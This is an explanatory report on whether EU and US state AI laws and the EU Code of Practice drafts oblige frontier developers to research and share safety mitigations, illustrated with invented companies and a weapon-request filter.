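# Duties to research AI risk mitigation and share the results: what AI regulation requires of developers

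## Developers, regulators and the kinds of duty

AI regulation governs how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. For the companies behind the most capable models, much of it sets out which dangers they must look for, what they must do about them, and whom they must inform. A duty to research risk mitigation would go further and require a company to look for better ways of preventing harm, while a duty to share would require it to pass on what it found. The European Union and several US states have laws that come close to both. Whether those laws require anyone to create or spread knowledge about safety, or only to report on their own models and accidents, depends on distinctions that people often blur when they talk about "AI safety rules".

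### The main instruments

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and has been taking effect in stages. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission supervises those developers through its AI Office. Its power to enforce the duties began on August 2, 2026, according to the Commission in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

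Developers may voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 10, 2025, and use it to show that they comply with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

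Congress has passed no comparable federal law, so the American rules come from the states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three that have enacted one:

- California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.
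- Illinois's SB 315 became law on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but some of its main requirements wait until 2028. One of these is a yearly independent audit, which no other US jurisdiction demands, as Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, points out.

All three could be short-lived. A House draft from June 2026, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

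At the international level there are only promises. The best known are the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which 20 leading AI companies signed, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

In this report, a developer is a company that trains an AI model and makes it available. EU texts use the term "provider", which the European Commission applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

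Every developer of a general-purpose model has some duties in the EU. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training material. The heavier duties fall on frontier developers, meaning those with the most capable models. Lawmakers have mostly identified these developers by the computing power used in training, which is a crude measure of capability but one that a company can work out before training begins.

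California's threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of the statute's duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, ten times lower, for what it calls a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". METR notes that the AI Office can exempt a model above that threshold or include one below it. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train would therefore normally carry the heavier duties in the EU and none under SB 53.

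California and the EU also define the harms differently. California's "catastrophic risk" means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The EU defines "systemic risk" much more loosely, to include harm to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

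The regulator's role can be split between bodies. The AI Office both receives information and investigates, but in California the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and only the Attorney General can seek a fine in court.

### A mitigation, a test and a report

Suppose a user asks a company's chatbot how to make a nerve agent. Before the request reaches the chatbot, a smaller program called a classifier identifies it as a request for help with a weapon and blocks it. The classifier is a mitigation because it lowers the chance that the model contributes to harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, also counts changes to the model itself as mitigations, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or making a trained model "unlearn" it.

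To test the filter, the company's staff write a thousand weapon requests, disguise them in various ways, and count how many get through. If forty do, the company knows that the filter missed 4 percent of that sample. The test measures the risk and may prompt someone to reduce it, but it doesn't improve the filter itself.

Some months later, a real user gets past the filter and people are hurt. The company informs the authorities, who can warn others or open an investigation. This is an incident report, and it doesn't change the filter either.

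*Article 55* of the EU AI Act, which sets extra duties for the most capable models, puts these activities into separate clauses. Developers must evaluate their models, including by deliberately attacking them; "assess and mitigate" systemic risks; and document and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice also distinguishes safeguards from the checks on them. In its *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025), signatories recognize the importance of continuously assessing whether their mitigations work. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) used this vocabulary before either text, describing model evaluations as a way to help assess risks and make better decisions about training and release.

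Mitigating a risk is also different from researching how to mitigate it. A company can mitigate a risk without doing any research by copying a well-known filter design. Research into mitigation means finding a design that lets through fewer than forty in a thousand, or showing why the usual design fails. A rule can require a working filter without requiring the company to look for a better one.

### Three degrees of obligation

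A binding duty is a legal obligation whose breach an authority can penalize. Article 55 imposes such a duty, and the European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to publish basic facts about new models and report incidents, but its fine of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers.

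Some promises become enforceable once a company has made them. California again has the clearest example. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework, a document on how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law prescribes the topics but leaves most of the content to the company. If the company wrote that it would retest its weapon filter every three months, skipping a test is a violation, even though no statute sets that interval. This duty is weaker than it sounds, because the company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

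In the EU, the European Commission can request mitigation measures when its own evaluation of a model raises serious concern, and the AI Office may talk to the developer first. If the developer offers commitments in those talks, *Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to make them binding by decision and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, where companies under investigation can offer remedies. Commitments under the Code of Practice have a weaker effect, although the Commission must take them into account when it sets a fine.

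A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires and no authority can enforce as such. Examples include the Seoul commitments and the access that US developers give the federal government to models before release. According to CSIS, the White House considered a compulsory review in spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, but the June executive order set up only a voluntary scheme. Binding statutes can also contain voluntary provisions. SB 53 uses the phrase "encouraged, but not required" for disclosures that go beyond industry best practice and for reporting incidents with models below the frontier.

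The distinction between voluntary and enforceable is not always clear, because SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company does not have to mention its weapon filter in a press release, but it may be in breach if it claims to have one that does not exist.

### What a developer can share, and with whom

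Developers hold three kinds of information relevant to safety: facts about a model, such as its intended uses, test results and remaining risks; facts about an incident, including when it happened, what went wrong and how bad it was; and methods that others can reuse. For example, "Our filter missed 4 percent of test requests" is a fact about a model. The filter's design, the examples used to train it and the mistakes to avoid make up a method, and only the method would help another company protect its own users.

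Who receives the information matters just as much. Regulators usually keep what they receive confidential. Confidentiality rules cover whatever authorities obtain under Article 55, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law, although the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary every year from 2027. Anyone, including rivals, can read what a developer publishes on its website, but SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. Outside researchers, such as academics and independent testers, may need access to the model itself or to internal data, usually on terms the developer sets. California requires a large developer to disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but does not require it to involve any. Other developers are the best placed to use a new safeguard, but they are also competitors.

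The grid pairs three kinds of information with four recipients. For each pair, it shows the strongest obligation that either Article 55 or SB 53 imposes.

| | Regulators | The public | Outside researchers | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about one model | Binding duty | Binding duty (California) | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Facts about an incident | Binding duty | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
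| A reusable method | Fragments only: corrective measures after a serious incident (EU) | Fragments only: the general approach to mitigation (California) | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The Illinois audit will change one cell of the table in 2028, when developers there will have to open their files to an independent auditor. The auditor will check whether the company followed its procedures, but won't be tasked with studying safeguards. The few entries in the bottom row fit a wider pattern. CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state laws and bills, the Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that all nine include four obligations, which are to have a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and mitigate them, but sharing methods with other developers is not among the obligations common to all.

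Three invented companies show how the grid works. All of them are large frontier developers that operate in California and the EU.

Alder tests its weapon filter before releasing a new model, as its framework requires, and finds the 4 percent leak. It then publishes a summary of the result on its website, as SB 53 requires. The summary gives the public information about one model, but a rival who reads it won't learn how to build a tighter filter.

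If a user gets past Birch's filter, obtains expert-level help from the model and releases a gas that seriously injures sixty people, Birch has 15 days to report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services. This is a binding duty to give a regulator facts about an incident. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. It doesn't have to explain how Birch repaired the filter. The EU comes closer to requiring that, since Article 55 also covers "possible corrective measures". The AI Office might therefore learn something reusable, but under a duty of confidentiality.

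If the police had caught Birch's user before the release and nobody had been hurt, SB 53 would not have required a report. In the EU, whether a report was required would depend on what counts as a "serious incident". The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes that definition as the weak point of the whole duty. As one example of the risk of underreporting, it cites a May 2026 incident that involved RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and that OpenAI did not report.

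Suppose Cedar's engineers design a filter that misses four requests in a thousand instead of forty, and Cedar installs it without telling anyone how it works. Cedar has reduced the risk from its own model, as Article 55 requires. It may need to mention the new filter in its California paperwork, but probably not in enough detail for a competitor to copy it, and it can redact trade secrets if it explains in general terms what it has removed and why. Cedar has therefore very likely broken no rule, even though every other developer could reuse the design and is still using filters that miss ten times as many requests.

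If Cedar had promised in its published framework to share important safeguards with other developers, its silence could count as a failure to comply with that framework, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But Cedar wrote the framework and could have left the promise out.

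## How the EU code of practice treats research and sharing

Cedar might have had to share its filter if an earlier draft of the EU's Code of Practice had been adopted. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, written by independent experts and published in March 2025, proposed that larger developers "shall share tools and best practices" for assessing and reducing systemic risk and "shall advance the state of the art". In the final version of July 2025, both ideas appear mainly in the recitals, which are introductory statements of principle that guide interpretation but create no duties by themselves. How much this change matters depends on what a code of practice can require of developers.

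### What the Code does in law

Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, mitigate risks, report incidents, and keep each model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. Their evaluations must use standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The article doesn't specify how many tests or which safeguards are enough.

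Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates codes of practice that spell out the Act's duties. The measures in a code must be proportionate to the risks, and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) should get simpler ways to comply. The AI Office and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, monitor whether the code is adequate. Because a code exists to help apply the Act, it can explain the Act's duties but not add to them, and industry critics of the drafts relied on this limit in their arguments.

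Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and the European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods would give them. Fines apply to breaches of the Act, not of the Code, but a signatory that ignores one of the Code's measures loses its most convenient evidence of compliance and may struggle to show that it met Article 55 in another way.

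Following every measure in the Code is not a complete defense. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, the final safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states in its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". If a signatory carries out every measure and its model then turns out to have a dangerous ability that nobody had in mind when the Code was written, Article 55 still obliges the company to assess and mitigate that risk. Earlier drafts likewise stated that a gap in the Code does not absolve developers of responsibility.

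Developers that don't sign must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. They can choose their own methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but the Code is probably still the standard for judging those methods. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models, writes that the AI Office now expects these developers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If that is right, a research duty in the Code would also have put pressure on companies that never signed it.

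### Signatories and enforcement

By September 2026, the Commission's list named 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, bringing that chapter's total to 22. This number overstates the chapter's reach, since according to the Commission it is relevant only to the few developers of the most advanced models. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, but Article 55 still binds them if they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

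Until August 2026 the Commission could do little to a developer that did not meet its obligations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) lists the powers the Commission now has: it can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). It can also require a developer to take a model off the market. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

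The AI Office's first formal requests for information, in August 2026, included extra questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk, Mätzler reports. The office also opened a complaint tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model, and it appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, a small staff for the job (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

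The effect on research and sharing is indirect. The AI Office can now ask Cedar how its filter works, and Cedar may face a fine if it doesn't answer. However, any answer it gives stays confidential.

### Four versions of the same clauses

The AI Office appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code, and about 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The stakeholders included companies, academics, civil society groups and government representatives. The first draft came out in November 2024, the second on December 19 and the third on March 11, 2025.

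The European Commission published the first draft of the code with an opening statement by the chairs, who conceded that the draft was "light in detail". They were still deliberating over key performance indicators (KPIs), the measurable targets that would show whether a company was keeping a promise. In its feedback form, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the EU AI Office asked participants the same question under many of the measures, "What KPI would you add for this measure?" The chairs received 354 submissions, and the second draft, a few weeks later, contained many numbers.

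The main clauses on research, sharing and mitigation then changed as follows.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods | Larger developers strive to improve on public evaluation methods (10.2) | Developers "shall advance the state of the art" in assessment and mitigation (II.4.9) | Encouragement to advance the state of the art (recital f) |
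| Exploratory research | A commitment, with a potential target of 10% of research hours (10.7) | A duty where necessary, with no target (II.4.9) | Open-ended testing of models (3.2) |
| Sharing | Evaluation tools and practices, with potential targets of 10 recipients and 3 tools (10.8) | Mitigation tools and practices as well, where necessary, with no targets (II.4.10) | Recognition that sharing has advantages (recital e) |
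| Mitigations | State of the art (Commitment 11) | State of the art and proportionate (II.6.2) | "Appropriate" (5.1) |

### The second draft and its 10 percent

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* contained broad commitments, more specific measures under each, and key performance indicators (KPIs) to track them. The chairs labeled the KPIs "potential" and described them as preliminary. Signing the code would be voluntary.

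Under Measure 10.2, SMEs could concentrate on running evaluations that others had published, while larger developers would commit to "actively striving to also improve on publicly available methods". The measure did not require them to publish their improvements, because Measure 10.8 covered publication. A company could have satisfied Measure 10.2 by building a better test for weapons knowledge and using it only in-house.

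Measure 10.7 covered exploratory work, such as research with no fixed endpoint or "open-ended red teaming", in which people attack a model without a checklist. It aimed to catch abilities and tendencies that nobody had thought to test for. Its KPI was the share of *all* research hours that internal staff spent on exploratory safety research. The target was 10 percent for larger developers, and zero for SMEs and for companies that release only open-source models.

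A laboratory with 1,000 researchers who each work 1,800 hours a year would have had a target of 180,000 hours, a tenth of its 1.8 million total, or about 100 full-time posts. Because the total includes research on making models more capable, expanding that research would also have raised the target. With 1,500 researchers, it would have been 150 posts. If the laboratory with 1,000 researchers employed 120 of them on safety, but 80 of those ran the standard tests before each release, only the other 40 would clearly count as doing exploratory research, and the company would be 60 posts short.

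Under Measure 10.8, developers would make their best practices for "evidence collection" widely accessible and strive to make evaluation tools available, especially to other developers and outside evaluators. The potential targets for larger companies were to share guidance on best practices with 10 relevant parties and to share each of three new evaluation tools with at least five other developers or evaluators, possibly the same five each time. The chairs preferred that the AI Office or another public body organize the exchange. Otherwise, industry associations could do it if they didn't exclude potential competitors.

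All of this concerned measuring risk, so Measure 10.8 would not have applied to Cedar's filter, which is a mitigation. If Cedar had built a clever method for testing filters, it would have had to consider sharing that method.

Commitment 11 covered mitigations. It grew out of a measure in the first draft that had covered both safety and security. Some respondents had wanted to know exactly which safeguards the Code would require. The chairs answered that the field "has few established solutions that are known to work", and that a fixed list could soon be outdated or even counterproductive. Developers would instead commit to state-of-the-art mitigations and consider a range of options, including making countermeasures or other safety tools available to others. A developer could therefore have counted sharing as a form of mitigation, but was free to choose another option instead.

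The clearest mention of research into better protection was in Commitment 12, on security. It "encouraged" but did not require signatories to "implement and advance research on" defenses strong enough to stop states from stealing their models.

### The third draft drops the numbers and widens the duties

In March 2025, the European Commission's third draft of the Code removed the KPIs. In the drafting plan at the front, the chairs warned stakeholders not to expect any in the final Code and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. They gave their reasons in notes under the individual measures. They removed the 10 percent target because it was "vulnerable to specification gaming", which means that a company could hit the number while missing its purpose. They said the sharing targets had the same weakness and "might have created perverse incentives". They also cited specification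 gaming under six measures in the part on risk analysis, so they were objecting to numerical targets in general, not to research in particular.

The text that remained on research and sharing became firmer. Measure II.4.9 replaced "striving" with "shall" and extended the research duty from evaluation to "systemic risk assessment and mitigation techniques", so the duty would for the first time have covered safeguards as well as tests. It applied only "when necessary to effectively assess or mitigate systemic risk" from the developer's own models, and only as appropriate for the company's size and the risk. The three examples of exploratory research all concerned assessment: new evaluation methods, research on how good evaluations are, and research in support of forecasting. A developer could plausibly have met the measure without working on safeguards, although the AI Office could have disagreed,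 citing the word "mitigation".

Under Measure II.4.10, larger developers would have to share tools and best practices for mitigation as well as evaluation with other developers, independent assessors, academics and companies that build on their models. They could release source code or, for more sensitive material, use secure channels. SMEs would use their best efforts to adopt what the larger companies shared. Developers would have no duty to hand over evaluation data, and they would be forbidden to share data that could, for instance, help someone train a model for misuse.

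Under this text, Cedar would have had to justify not sharing its filter, because the filter is a mitigation tool, it is better than anything Cedar's rivals have, and Cedar is a large company. Its lawyers would have pointed to the same "when necessary" condition, which also governed sharing, and argued that Cedar's own models are safe whether or not anyone else has the filter. They might have won.

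The third draft also required developers to state in their safety frameworks, where appropriate, that no mitigation yet exists for a given level of risk. It did not require them to develop one. The chairs gave the example of an AI system that can fully automate cyberattacks at the scale of a well-resourced state. They wrote that the security needed for such a model did "not yet exist" and was "the subject of active research". A public list of such gaps would help researchers looking for problems to work on.

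### What the final text keeps

In recital (e) of the final chapter, signatories "recognise the advantages of collaborative efficiency", for example by sharing evaluation methods or infrastructure. A recital in the third draft had a similar sentence about "sharing the load", but its examples also included best practices. In recital (e), signatories also recognize that cooperation with the companies that license or build on their models, and with civil society and academia, may involve agreements to share information relevant to mitigation while protecting sensitive information. The recital does not commit signatories to make such agreements.

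Recital (f), on innovation, comes almost directly from the statement of principles at the front of the earlier drafts. Signatories recognize that the chapter "should encourage" them to advance the state of the art in safety and security. Samwald and colleagues added the example of methods that block help with biological weapons without making a model less useful in medicine. Such methods take more technical effort than blunt ones. Under the recital, if a developer can show that a cheaper or simpler method is at least as safe, the method should count as an advance and merit consideration for wider use. This gives a company that wants to replace an expensive safeguard a small incentive to do the research and show the results to the AI Office.

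Some exploratory work remains as an operative measure. Under Measure 3.2, a signatory's model evaluations include open-ended testing for unexpected behavior. This preserves the purpose of the old Measure 10.7 fairly well, but the company is testing its own model and can do so with existing methods.

Measure 5.1 requires "appropriate" safeguards, where both earlier drafts required "state-of-the-art" ones. This weakens the requirement less than the wording suggests, because under recital (a) appropriate safeguards will often have to be at least state of the art, a term the Code uses for the forefront of research and practice. The exception is when a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The examples of mitigations still include offering safety tools to other actors, as one option among several.

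Measure 8.2 of the final Code requires signatories to give the people responsible for managing systemic risk appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the measure by its wording, context and purpose, and compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries. The measure could help an underfunded safety team argue for a bigger budget, but it covers only risk management, which a company could staff generously without having anyone look for new safeguards.

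Those methods of interpretation give the recitals some indirect force. If the AI Office and a signatory disagreed about whether a five-year-old filter design was still "appropriate", the AI Office could cite recitals (a) and (f) to argue that safeguards should keep up with the field. It would find it much harder to use recital (e) to make Cedar publish its design, because a signatory that recognizes the advantages of something has not promised to do it.

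### Whether the targets deserved to go

The chairs were right that companies could have gamed the 10 percent target. If the laboratory with 1,000 researchers retitled 400 of them as engineers without changing their work, its counted research hours would fall to 1.08 million and its target to 108,000 hours, so it would need 60 exploratory posts instead of 100. It could also relabel ordinary product research, such as studies of why a chatbot gives odd answers, as exploratory safety research.

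The sharing targets were even easier to meet. A developer could email one document to ten academics, or split one testing tool into three and send the parts to the same five evaluators. The chairs didn't say which perverse incentives they had in mind, but counting tools rewards making many trivial ones over one important one, and it might tempt a company to hold back a finished tool until it needs it to meet a target.

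However, a number that companies can inflate is still informative when it is very low. A laboratory that spent 1 percent of its research hours on exploratory safety work would have found it difficult to reach 10 percent by relabelling other work, and the AI Office would have known which laboratory to examine. Under a standard like "as appropriate for the size of their organisation", the same laboratory can say that 1 percent is appropriate. Officials then have to prove otherwise case by case, which is a real burden with 36 people to evaluate models.

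*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, focused mainly on the burden on developers. It objected to committing them to "a specific percentage of engineering hours". The complaint best fits Measure 10.4, whose potential KPI would have had a company spend 75 percent as many engineering hours on drawing out a model's full abilities in the most important tests as on its largest non-safety project. The objection also applies to the 10 percent target. Hours measure effort, so a company that automated its red teaming could find more problems in less staff time and still score worse. The chairs accepted part of this objection when they dropped the Measure 10.4 targets, conceding that counting engineering hours seemed wrong for the size and structure of many developers.

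The paper also warned that redundant requirements, such as six-monthly reports, would divert safety staff. The burden of sharing seems modest. Three tools need documentation and someone to answer questions about them, and the second draft already had developers consider adding engineers for this work so that safety researchers would not lose time. Filling a hundred research posts is a heavier burden, at least for a laboratory that has to recruit researchers or move them from other projects.

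The paper recommended that future drafts follow the AI Act closely, "avoiding significant expansions or divergences from the legal text", and Article 55 contains nothing about research budgets or helping competitors. There is still a decent case for reading a research duty into it, because a developer must mitigate systemic risks, and if no known method works, it has to find one or keep the model off the market. The chairs also described the state of the art in risk assessment as "under-developed". This supports a duty to do research when the developer's own model needs it, which is roughly how the chairs worded Measure II.4.9, but not a requirement to set aside a fixed share of all research hours, which would apply even if a company's models posed no unsolved problem.

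A duty to share is harder to derive from Article 55. The chairs argued that models interact, so a malfunction in one company's model could set off a chain reaction in another's. This makes sense for AI agents that trade or negotiate with each other, because Cedar cannot fully assess its own agent without knowing how the others behave. The argument works badly for a filter that blocks help with weapons. If Cedar's model refuses to help someone make a nerve agent and the person goes to a rival whose filter fails, the harm comes from the rival's model, and Article 55 makes Cedar answerable only for the risks of its own. The public would be safer if both companies had the better filter, but that is an argument for changing the Act, which the drafters of a code could not do.

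The worry about gaming therefore explains the first change, deleting a number, but not the second, turning "shall share" into "recognise the advantages". The final chapter has none of the explanatory notes that the chairs attached to their drafts, so the motive for the second change can only be inferred. The weak legal basis is the most likely explanation for the change to sharing. It is a less convincing explanation for the change to research, since the March text had already tied that duty to what a developer's own models required.

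## When a developer is legally bound to do safety research

The third draft of the Code would have required larger developers to advance the state of the art, but the final text only encourages them to. Other rules may still oblige a developer to do research: it must test its models, it cannot release one whose risks are unacceptable, and it may have to pay damages if someone is hurt.

### Five duties under one name

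A duty to research is a legal obligation to find out something the developer does not already know. The definition is broad, because the missing knowledge might be recently published or might not exist anywhere. It covers at least five different obligations, only some of which appear in EU and US state laws.

| Duty | Example: a filter that blocks weapon requests | In force? |
|---|---|---|
| Test one's own model | Count how many disguised requests get through | Yes |
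| Keep up with published science | Retest after a university publishes a new disguise | Yes for signatories of the Code; for others, by implication |
| Develop new mitigations | Design a filter that leaks less than any known one | By implication, if no existing method is enough and the developer wants to go ahead |
| Spend a set amount | Put a tenth of research hours into exploratory safety work | No; the EU drafters removed this target |
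| Carry out a study that a regulator orders | Find out why filters fail more often in Finnish | No |

The clearest duty is to test. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires testing directly, and California's SB 53 has a similar effect by holding large frontier developers to the assessment methods in their own frameworks.

None of the European Commission's enforcement powers clearly lets it set a developer a research question. The closest thing is Measure 9.2 of the Code's safety chapter (Samwald et al.), which commits signatories to investigate the causes of a serious incident, including how a safeguard failed or how someone got around it. If a user of Birch's chatbot gets past the filter and gasses sixty people, Birch has to do research to find out how that happened, but only into that one event.

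### How a state-of-the-art clause works

Lawmakers can't list the right tests for models that don't exist yet, but they can require developers to use the best methods available at the time. The duty then changes as methods improve, without anyone amending the law. Article 55 takes this approach to evaluations, and the Code does so in much more detail.

The Code's glossary distinguishes three levels of methods. "Best practice" is what developers of the most capable models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. The "state of the art" is the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond best practice. "More innovative" methods go beyond the state of the art. A signatory that must use "at least" the state of the art therefore can't justify an old test by showing that all its competitors use it.

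Three measures in a row set this standard for assessing risk:

- **Evaluation (Measure 3.2).** Signatories test what the model can do and tends to do, for example by attacking it or by checking whether people with the model do better at a dangerous task than people without it. They must include open-ended testing for behavior nobody expected.
- **Risk modeling (Measure 3.3).** They map the routes by which the model could lead to harm.
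- **Risk estimation (Measure 3.4).** They estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos calls modeling and estimation a major advance because companies usually just compare test scores with a capability threshold. With these extra steps, a developer can estimate how often attacks would happen. Alder knows that its filter misses 4 percent of weapon requests. Suppose it also estimates that 200 people a year will seriously try to get help with a nerve agent, that each will try once, and that one in fifty of those who succeed could carry out an attack. Eight people would get through each year, leading to an estimated 0.16 attacks a year, or about one every six years. A filter that missed 2 percent would halve that rate, and Cedar's filter, which misses 0.4 percent, would reduce it to about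 one attack every sixty years.

Every input except the 4 percent is a guess. Replacing the guesses with better estimates would take research, such as interviews with weapons experts, a study of past attacks, or perhaps an experiment. But the Code does not require numbers, so a signatory may express its estimate as a word such as "moderate", which takes much less work and is much harder to check.

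The same duties include keeping up with science. Measure 3.1 has signatories gather information that isn't tied to their own model, such as by reviewing literature and interviewing experts. Under Measure 7.6, signatories may need to update a model report when evaluation methods materially improve, if the improvement undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable. If a university publishes a disguise in May that gets past most filters, Alder can't keep relying on the test it ran in February.

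None of this requires developers to advance the state of the art. A state-of-the-art clause only requires companies to catch up with the best existing methods, so if they all wait for someone else to publish better ones, they can all comply without the methods improving.

Evaluation is a partial exception. Appendix 3 of the Code requires tests to be rigorous as well as up to date: accurate in the test setting, informative about behavior outside it, and reproducible. For some risks, even the best published test may well reveal too little about behavior outside the test setting. A signatory that used a poor test of manipulation because no good one existed would meet the state-of-the-art requirement but not the rigor requirement, and could meet both only by building a better test. The appendix seems to allow for this, since it requires adequate computing power, engineering support, and enough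 time for staff to design new evaluations, with 20 business days as an appropriate minimum in most cases. This is probably the closest the Code comes to an outright duty to create knowledge, though it concerns measuring risk rather than reducing it. The AI Office might also accept the best available test with a frank statement of its limits, since Article 55 calls for "standardised" protocols and a test newly invented by one company wouldn't be standardized.

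The glossary leaves unclear whether unpublished work counts as part of the forefront. It would be strange to expect one developer to match a filter that another keeps secret. But if secret work doesn't count, each company that withholds a method also keeps the legal standard lower for everyone else.

### Invent or stop

The Code requires safeguards to be "appropriate", which its glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether that takes best practice, the state of the art, or something beyond it. Under Commitment 5, the purpose is to make the risk acceptable. If no existing safeguard can do that, an "appropriate" one may be one that nobody has invented yet.

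Combined with the stop condition in Measure 4.2, this gives an argument for a research duty that the Code never states outright:

1. A developer must mitigate the systemic risks of its model (Article 55).
2. A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if those risks are acceptable under criteria it has set in its safety framework (Measure 4.2).
3. With the safeguards it has now, the risks of this model are not acceptable.
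4. No method that the developer can obtain would make them acceptable.
5. So the developer must invent a method that does, or not go ahead.

The first premise is in the Act and hard to dispute, but the second binds only signatories. A developer that hasn't signed must still mitigate risk under Article 55. But "mitigate" ordinarily means to reduce, so the developer could argue that it complied by reducing the risk as far as anyone knows how before releasing the model. The Commission could still order it to do more or to withdraw the model, but an official would have to make that decision, whereas a signatory has agreed in advance to stop.

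The fourth premise is less far-fetched than it may sound, because the chairs already thought it true of the security needed for a model that can automate state-level cyberattacks. The word "obtain" also matters, because if Cedar would license its filter, Alder could pay for a license instead of doing any research.

The biggest weakness is the "or" in the conclusion. Alder can comply by keeping the model in the lab, or by restricting access to it, which Measure 4.2 mentions alongside withholding or recalling a model. Suppose Alder used a contract and some identity checks to sell only to vetted customers, and serious attempts fell from 200 a year to 20. Without improving its leaky 4 percent filter, Alder would then have an estimate of one attack in about sixty years, the same as Cedar's with an open release.

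The Code therefore sets a condition on going ahead, and how much research it causes depends on how strongly a company wants to go ahead. A company that has just paid for a large training run probably wants to very much. The pressure is even greater if the risk becomes unacceptable after release, for example because someone posts a reliable way around the filter, since stopping would then mean taking the product away from paying customers.

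Measure 8.2, on resources for the people who manage risk, becomes relevant once a company has decided to develop a new safeguard. A safety team told to find one before the launch date, with two engineers and no computing budget, could reasonably cite the measure to ask for more. If the company decides to stop instead, the measure gives the team no claim to a research budget.

### Copying, lenient limits and weaker models

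Suppose Alder's framework accepts an estimated risk of no more than one nerve agent attack in fifty years. Alder does no research on safeguards and installs the best published filter it can find, which misses 2 percent of requests. The estimated risk is then one attack in twelve or thirteen years, so Alder can't release the model widely, and the argument holds. If the published filter had missed only 0.4 percent, copying would have been enough. The Code allows copying, but it requires Alder to test the copy, because signatories must assess whether their safeguards work as planned, whether people have got around them, and how likely they are to become less effective. A filter that Cedar built for its own model could miss more requests on Alder's.

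Birch sets an easier standard in its framework, which accepts one attack in five years. Birch estimates that the model with the old 4 percent filter would lead to one attack in six years, so the model passes and Birch does not have to invent a new safeguard.

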